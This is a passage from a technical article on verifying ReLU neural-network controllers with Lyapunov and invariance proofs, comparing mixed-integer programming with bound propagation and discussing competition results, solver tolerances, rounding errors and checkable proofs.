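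The times for the controllers that Yang and colleagues trained themselves show what makes these proofs slow. These networks use leaky ReLUs, which return a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. In the rows where the controller receives only part of the state, a second network called an observer estimates the rest, and the proof includes the estimation errors as extra states.

| System | States in the proof | Neurons in controller and observer | Lyapunov function | Time |
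|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 32 | network, 40 neurons | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 32 | network, 40 neurons | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 40 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 | quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 32 | quadratic | 8.9 h |

The six-state quadrotor has the smallest controller, with 16 neurons, yet its proof took 120 times as long as the pendulum's. The difficulty comes from the number of states and the nonlinear plant. A mixed-integer solver would handle 16 neurons easily, but encoding them exactly would not remove either source of difficulty.

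For the quadrotor, the condition mattered more than the solver. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease on the whole box, a gradient search kept finding real violations during training, so no verifier could have proved that condition. The proof succeeded when they required the decrease only inside the sublevel set.

### Lyapunov proofs in 2026

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* reports times and success rates for a mixed-integer check on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, each with two states and a ReLU controller of 177 parameters. Testing each system with six kinds of Lyapunov function and five random seeds gave 60 runs, each with 15 minutes for training and certification together. Of these runs, 59 ended with a certified region.

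This success rate is weak evidence about false failures, because training resumes whenever the solver rejects a candidate. On the pendulum, one kind of Lyapunov function always passed in the first round, while another needed 9.4 rounds on average, with a rejection before each extra round. Some of those rejections may have been false, because the program encloses the plant's dynamics rather than representing them exactly. The paper doesn't separate false rejections from real violations, and the one unsuccessful run could have failed in training or in certification.

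The final stage, which enlarges the certified region ring by ring without retraining, is the best measure of the solver's own speed. On a desktop processor with 14 parallel workers, this stage took 88 to 137 seconds on average for the pendulum and 10 to 35 seconds for path tracking, depending on the Lyapunov function. Mixed-integer checks are therefore practical for systems with two states. The paper leaves higher dimensions to future work and doesn't time a bound propagator on the same candidates.

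Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, test systems with up to eight states but do not test a mixed-integer solver. They work in continuous time with a bounded disturbance, and require V to decrease everywhere outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Their Lyapunov functions are smooth networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about ReLU controllers in discrete time. They compare three programs on the same computer: α,β-CROWN; dReal, a general solver for formulas with nonlinear functions; and their own branch and bound, which uses a smooth function's slope and curvature to bound it on each box. The table shows the times to prove the decrease with the smallest Lyapunov networks.

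| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Own program, CPU | Own program, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s, 2 of 4 runs timed out | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | 3.8 s | numerical error | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s, 3 of 4 runs timed out | numerical error | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cart pole | 4 | over 4 h | numerical error | 89 s | 13 s |
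| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | numerical error | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

α,β-CROWN proved the decrease for only one of the six systems, but none of the other five results shows that its bounds were too loose. In four cases the bound computation returned "not a number", and in the fifth the program crashed. A table that listed only "certified" and "not certified" would have made bound propagation look far less precise than the evidence supports. Other parts of the same proofs worked. To show that V is positive, for example, α,β-CROWN took 14 seconds on the quadrotor and 11 on the robot arm.

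The last two columns show the effect of the GPU, because the algorithm is the same in both. The GPU makes almost no difference with two states. For the cart pole, it was about 7 times faster with the smallest Lyapunov network and 22 times faster with the largest, and for the quadrotor it was 14 times faster. Some of the advantage Yang and colleagues found over the mixed-integer method could therefore come from hardware alone.

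### What the competition results can show

VNN-COMP has included Lyapunov problems since 2024. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the first set, LSNC, which uses models of a planar quadrotor with a shallow ReLU controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function. Each problem covers a random part of the original region. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the set and scaled the parts so that their difficulty suited the time limit. The share of problems that a tool solves therefore doesn't show whether it could certify the whole region.

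A later version, LSNC-ReLU, uses a fully connected ReLU network with 275 parameters and six inputs, which mixed-integer constraints can encode exactly. In 2026 it had 80 problems and a total time budget of 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per problem. The control benchmark cersyve had 12 problems, with about 90 seconds for each. By comparison, the full quadrotor proof by Yang and colleagues took over an hour.

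The scoring gives 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a timeout, an error or an "unknown". This is sensible for a competition because it heavily penalizes unsound answers. But readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a tool failed because its bounds were loose or because its search was slow. Faster answers within the time limit also earn no extra points.

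SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered in 2026, could help fill this gap. It runs a gradient search, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, all without splitting, and returns "unknown" if the bounds don't prove the property. If SuperSimple returns "unknown" without running out of time and another tool proves the property, that is a false failure of unsplit bound propagation. The organizers publish every tool's results, so anyone could count these cases for the control benchmarks.

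The top eight of the 13 tools all ran on the GPU machine. The ranking doesn't show whether exact or relaxed methods are better, because the leading tools use exact constraints where the networks are small enough. α,β-CROWN, which came first, uses bound propagation but also solves mixed-integer programs on smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU.

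Bound propagators are still getting faster on these problems. The α,β-CROWN team's entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, introduces Clip-and-Verify, which can cut the time for Lyapunov proofs by more than half. It discards the parts of a box where the linear bounds already prove the property. In the running example, CROWN's bound is 1.25 − 0.75x, which is at most 1 when x ≥ 1/3, so only the states from −1 to 1/3 remain. On that interval the best linear bound is 0.625, so the facet passes without a split.

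### The missing false-failure rates

No published study appears to report false-failure rates for exact and relaxed checks on the same invariance queries. The Lyapunov studies all require a decreasing function. Karg and Lucia checked pure invariance with mixed-integer programs but gave no times. Song and colleagues checked it with α,β-CROWN but didn't compare the results with a mixed-integer program. They also searched for sets that would pass, so the 100% pass rate doesn't show how often α,β-CROWN would reject an arbitrary invariant set.

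The best indirect evidence of how often incomplete checks falsely fail is that Chung and Kousik's certified sets grew after they replaced an incomplete check with a complete one. But the size of a retrained set doesn't measure the false-failure rate, and their incomplete check may have been weaker than today's bound propagation with splitting.

### The case for exact constraints

Mixed-integer programming works best when the set is a polytope, the plant is linear or piecewise affine, and the ReLU network is small. If the solver finishes, it returns either the exact margin of each facet, up to numerical tolerance, or a state from which the system really does leave the set. A set can pass even if its margin is zero.

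Mixed-integer programming also avoids the computation needed to split many states. For a linear plant with 12 states and a controller with 40 unstable neurons, cutting every state's range into eight pieces would give 8¹², or about 69 billion, boxes. The mixed-integer program has only 40 binary variables.

Li and colleagues object that mixed-integer methods suit only problems with special structure, such as fairly shallow ReLU networks, and make little use of GPUs. The objection about structure is hard to answer for a nonlinear plant, because enclosing the plant's dynamics can cause false failures. The objections matter much less for a linear plant and a controller with a few dozen neurons, where earlier tests suggest that checking each facet takes seconds.

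### The case for bound propagation

Bound propagation handles many more kinds of problem, including nonlinear plants and controllers with smooth activation functions such as tanh, without extra binary variables. It also uses GPUs well, as the tests by Wei and colleagues show. It outperformed mixed-integer tools by a wide margin on the multi-step problems of Akinwande and colleagues.

Training on the verifier's bounds can also make the proof easier. Li and colleagues report that, for a planar quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

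The main weakness is still the growth in the number of boxes. Wei and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on that number for smooth functions. With bounds that use the slope at the centre of each box, the limit grows as (1/δ)^(n/2), where n is the number of states and δ is the accuracy the proof needs. For an invariance check, δ is roughly the size of the margin. If the margin becomes ten times smaller, the limit rises by a factor of 10 with two states, 1,000 with six and 10,000 with eight. A ReLU isn't smooth at its kink, so boxes that contain a kink can need even more splits.

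### Choosing a method

For any system, it makes sense to start with a gradient search and one pass of bound propagation, since both usually take seconds. A search that finds no witness still gives an initial upper bound on the margin. For example, if the largest value of cᵀg(x) it finds for a facet with limit 1 is 0.95, the margin is at most 0.05.

The table lists what to try if the first pass is inconclusive. A margin counts as wide if it is at least a tenth of the distance from the centre of the set to the facet. The numerical limits are rough because they come from Lyapunov proofs and output-range problems rather than direct tests of invariance. For a case near a limit, running both methods on one facet is a better guide than the table.

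| States | Unstable neurons | Plant | Margin | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Up to about 60 | Linear or piecewise affine | Any, including zero | One mixed-integer program per facet, with tightened pre-activation bounds |
| Up to 6 | Hundreds | Linear or piecewise affine | Wide | Bound propagation with input splitting |
| Up to 6 | Hundreds | Linear or piecewise affine | Narrow | Input splitting, then exact constraints for a few neurons in the boxes that remain |
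| More than 6 | Hundreds | Linear or piecewise affine | Wide or narrow | Neuron splitting, or exact constraints for selected neurons |
| Up to 4 | Any number | Smooth nonlinear | Wide or narrow | Bound propagation through plant and controller together, with input splitting |
| 5 to 8 | Any number | Smooth nonlinear | Wide | The same, with a GPU and a time limit of hours |
| 5 to 8 | Any number | Smooth nonlinear | Narrow | A set with more margin, or retraining, before a long run |
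| More than 8 | Any number | Smooth nonlinear | Wide | Optimized slopes with few splits, or retraining on the verifier's bounds |
| More than 8 | Any number | Smooth nonlinear | Narrow | A different candidate set or controller |

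## Judging a failed check and a passed one

A failed check often comes with a witness, a state whose successor supposedly leaves the candidate set. Running that state through the real closed loop takes one evaluation of the network and the plant, so it should be done before discarding the set or using more computing time.

### Replaying the witness

1. Check that the witness x satisfies every inequality of S.
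2. Compute u = π(x) with the actual network, including any clipping layers.
3. Compute the successor from the plant's own equations instead of their enclosure. If the model has a disturbance, use the value that the solver chose for it.
4. Check whether the successor violates a facet.

In the running example with weight 2.5, the relaxed program returns x = 0 with a successor of 1.25. This witness is false, because the network's real output at 0 is 0 and so the real successor is also 0. With weight 1.9, the program returns x = 1, whose real successor is 1.1, so S is not invariant and using a better solver would not change the result.

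Step 1 matters because solvers work to a tolerance. With weight 2 the closed loop is x⁺ = x, and a solver might return x = 1.000001 as a witness. That state and its successor both lie outside S, so the witness doesn't disprove invariance. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition checks a witness's input with no tolerance. A tolerance there would enlarge the input region, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. However, a witness whose output misses the violation by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, though it doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

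The organizers tightened these rules after Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that rounding made some witnesses violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For a linear plant we can avoid the ambiguity by replaying the witness in exact fractions, since a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares with zero. If the exact replay and the deployed controller disagree, the violation is smaller than the rounding error, and the set has no usable margin.

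A witness can also be a real violation of a condition stronger than invariance. For example, the controller u = −2.5x + 0.1 violates the decrease condition for V(x) = x² at x = 0 but keeps S invariant. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* criticizes earlier continuous-time methods for the same reason. Their conditions were sufficient but not necessary, so the methods could reject a valid barrier function and could never prove that one was invalid.

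### Why a safe replay doesn't prove invariance

A safe replay shows only that the one state returned by the solver is safe. With the controller whose output weights are −2.1 and 4.1, for example, the relaxed program for the facet x ≤ 1 again returns x = 0, this time with a claimed successor of 2.05. The real successor is 0, so the witness is false. Yet the set isn't invariant, because the state −1 moves to 1.1. The relaxed maximum is at 0 because the relaxation error is largest there, so its location doesn't indicate where the real violations are.

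Searching for other violations is worthwhile, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small classifiers to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and classify others correctly. They kept 206 planted violations that neither a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second suite of attacks could find. In two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs. Ordinary training is unlikely to hide violations this well, but nothing rules it out.

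### Finding the cause of a false failure

If the replay is safe and further searching finds no violation, the upper bound may be too loose. The looseness may come from the controller's relaxation, the plant's enclosure or an unfinished search. Making one part exact at a time shows which one is responsible.

The cubic plant x⁺ = 3x − 0.8x³ + u, with u = −2.5x, illustrates this. The table gives the upper bound on x⁺, which must not exceed 1, for two enclosures of x³.

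| Controller | Plant | Enclosure −x³ ≤ 1 | Enclosure −x³ ≤ (1 − x)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed | enclosed | 2.05 | 1.65 |
| exact | enclosed | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| relaxed | exact | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| exact | exact | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the sloping enclosure, the check passes when only the controller is modeled exactly but not when only the plant is, so the controller's relaxation causes the failure. With the constant enclosure, neither change is enough alone, so both the controller and the plant need tightening.

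In practice, diagnosing a failed check requires testing only the facet that failed. A mixed-integer encoding represents the controller exactly. For a sine or a cube, an enclosure with many short segments is close enough to exact for one diagnostic run.

The relaxed solution gives a quicker estimate. With the constant enclosure, it has x = 0, an output of 0.5 for neuron 2 and a value of −1 for the cube, while both true values are 0. The neuron's error adds 1.25 to the successor and the cube's adds 0.8, which add up to the whole 2.05. This is only a guide, because the maximum moves once one error is removed, for example to x = 1 when the controller is exact.

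If both parts are exact and the check is still inconclusive, the search is unfinished. More time is worthwhile if the solver's log shows the upper bound still falling towards the limit. But if the limit is 1 and the largest value actually reached is 0.9999, it is better to try a slightly different set. Once the cause of an inconclusive check is known, splitting, tighter bounds or retraining can address it. Crashes and "not a number" results should be reported as bugs.

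### What solver tolerances can hide

A passed check is as open to doubt as a failed one. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and it accepts a binary variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. With large big-M constants, the second tolerance is enough to invalidate the encoding.

Suppose the running example uses M = 100,000 in place of the true bounds. Neuron 2 should be off at x = 1, but if its binary variable is 0.00001 instead of 0, the constraint z₂ ≤ Mδ allows it to output 1. The computed successor can then be 3 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 3 instead of 0.5. With the true bound u = 1, the same error in the binary variable changes the successor by at most 0.000025.

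Such a leak adds false solutions without removing true ones, so by itself it causes false failures, which a replay exposes. The large constant can also cause a false pass, because the solver stops improving a linear program once no variable would raise the objective by more than about 10⁻⁶ per unit. If a variable can still grow by 100,000 units, the reported maximum can be up to 0.1 too low.

Reading the wrong number from the log can also produce a false pass. Gurobi normally stops when its best solution and its upper bound differ by less than 0.01 percent, so it might report the problem as solved with a best value of 0.99998 and a bound of 1.00004. Only the bound applies to all the states in S, so the check must compare the bound with the limit. In this example the bound exceeds the limit, so the check fails.

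### Verifiers fooled by rounding

Bound propagation has no binary variables that could take slightly fractional values, but every addition and multiplication rounds its result. In single precision, adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 has no effect. A small controller with moderate weights rarely produces such numbers, but a network designed to cause verification errors can.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that uses Gurobi, on image classifiers. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then looked for a tiny change that altered the real network's classification. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network arithmetic and found a change that contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases. The count ranged from 8 of 64 images with one implementation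 to 32 of 64 with another.

These images were chosen to have almost no margin. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits robust but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness prevented false proofs here. When Jia and Rinard were free to design the network, they got CROWN to produce false proofs too.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) constructs networks in which two huge numbers cancel and leave a small term that decides the answer. Whether that term survives depends on the order of the additions. Every version of the simplest network had a violation, but MIPVerify reported that none existed, whichever of three solvers it used. Very small random changes to the weights defeated this particular attack.

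Neither study tested a controller, and both used software that is now more than five years old. If an engineer trained the controller in-house and the margin is a few percent, I'd worry much less about rounding than about the plant model. A certifying authority that receives a network from a vendor has more reason to worry about rounding, since the vendor may have a motive to hide a defect.

Borderline cases also occur without an adversary. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted witnesses that missed a violation by up to a millionth, the number of incorrect results in the regular track of the 2025 competition rose from 62 to 495. One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 437 of them. α,β-CROWN had none with or without this tolerance.

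### Software errors

A verifier whose algorithm is sound can still have bugs in its code. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on their planted violations, and three of them certified networks that contained one. When splitting neurons, α,β-CROWN wrongly certified 10 of the 20 cases with average pooling, an operation used in image networks. The cause was a wrong assumption in the auto_LiRPA library, which its developers have since fixed. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses the same library and had the same error, so agreement between two tools is weak evidence when they share code.

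The results are more reassuring for ReLU controllers. None of the verifiers gave a false pass on the 137 planted violations in ReLU networks without pooling or attention layers. However, only 31 of those violations were in fully connected networks, the usual type for a controller.

Errors in the query are harder for such benchmarks to catch. In the PVTOL proof, the solver worked correctly, but the code skipped nearly half of the region. A simple test is to run the check on a claim known to be false. Simulation of the running example finds successors up to 0.5, so we can keep S as the input region, lower the limit on x⁺ from 1 to 0.49, and run the same code again. If it still passes, something is broken. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark tests verifiers the same way, using 100 networks built from logical formulas whose answers are known in advance.

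### When the deployed loop is a different one

The proof applies to the g that was checked, and the installed system may have a different one. After the export, someone may have compressed the network to 8-bit numbers, changed the scaling of a sensor or added a filter. The simplest protection is to run the check on the exact file that goes into the controller, with the scaling and clipping included.

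Any unavoidable difference must stay within the margin. An error in the deployed input acts like a disturbance, so the margin of 0.5 in the running example covers any output error up to 0.5.

Recorded data can reveal errors in the plant model that no solver can detect. The test compares the model's prediction with the recorded successor for each logged state and input. If they differ by more than the allowed disturbance, the proof doesn't apply to this plant. Passing the test doesn't prove the model correct, and motion between samples needs a separate bound.

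### Outward rounding and safety margins

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite its own rounding errors by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT, which came third in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, keeps its bounds sound under floating-point arithmetic, according to its developers. Such bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed controller also rounds, so its outputs may fall outside them. Jia and Rinard therefore argue that a verifier should specify which implementations its results cover.

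To make the check cover the deployed controller, we can add a safety margin by requiring a bound of at most d − τ instead of d, where τ is larger than any error that rounding can cause. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed τ guarantees nothing, because some networks amplify rounding errors enormously. For a small controller, we can calculate how large τ must be. On S, the running example's controller handles numbers no larger than 2.5, so in single precision its output is off by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The margin of 0.5 is more than a million times larger.

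Jia and Rinard also discuss solvers that calculate in exact fractions. They expected these to be too slow for image networks, and pointed out that the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Speed may be less of a problem for a controller with a few dozen neurons. They also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the verifier and the controller can compute identical numbers.

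### Proofs that another program can check

A violation is easy to confirm by running the input through the network, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes. A pass covers infinitely many states, so confirming it requires a written proof.

For the running example, the proof of x⁺ ≤ 1 fits in a few lines. Cut S at 0. On [0, 1], neuron 2 is off and the following inequalities hold:

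- x − z₁ ≤ 0, multiplied by 2.5;
- z₂ ≤ 0, multiplied by 2.5;
- x ≤ 1, multiplied by 0.5.

Adding them gives 3x − 2.5z₁ + 2.5z₂ ≤ 0.5, and the left side is x⁺. On [−1, 0], neuron 2 is on, and the inequalities are:

- −z₁ ≤ 0, multiplied by 2.5;
- x + z₂ ≤ 0, multiplied by 2.5;
- x ≤ 0, multiplied by 0.5.

These add up to x⁺ ≤ 0.

A checker can verify the proof regardless of how the solver found the multipliers. It confirms that the multipliers are non-negative, that the left sides add up to the facet expression, that the right sides add up to no more than the limit, that each inequality is valid on its piece, and that the pieces cover S. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* specifies such proofs in exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

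*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that goes through the tree of splits and recomputes these sums. If numerical instability caused a wrong pass, the check fails at one of the leaves and the user gets a warning. However, a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and a method that always gave short proofs would settle a famous open question in complexity theory.

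The user must then trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker in Marabou, a verifier that produces proofs, itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) develop a replacement in Imandra, a system in which programmers can both write code and prove properties of it. The replacement uses exact arithmetic, which makes checking slower, so the 2023 design offers several modes that trade reliability against speed.

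Proofs are not yet routine. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues still listed them as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### What to report

A report should let a reader repeat the check and see how close it came to the opposite result. The table lists the information this requires, with entries for the running example.

| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The exact network file, with a checksum; two ReLU neurons, output weights −2.5 and 2.5, no clipping |
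| Plant | x⁺ = 3x + u, no disturbance, no model error allowed for |
| Candidate set | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Condition | Invariance only, no decrease of V |
| Method | Mixed-integer program per facet, with neuron bounds −1 and 1; solver name and version |
| Numerical settings | Double precision, all tolerances, required margin τ |
| Hardware and time | Machine, time limit, time used for each facet |
| Result for each facet | Upper bound 0.5, largest real successor found 0.5, limit 1 |
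| Independent check | Proof checked in exact fractions, or "none" |
| Not covered | Motion between samples, sensor errors, differences between the model and the real plant |

For a failed check, the report should also give the witness to full precision, its claimed successor and its replayed successor. If the replay was safe, the verdict is "unknown", and the report should add the upper bound at the time limit and the results of making the controller and the plant exact. For the relaxed check with weight 2.5, the report would list a witness of 0, a claimed successor of 1.25, a replayed successor of 0 and a bound of 0.5 with an exact controller.
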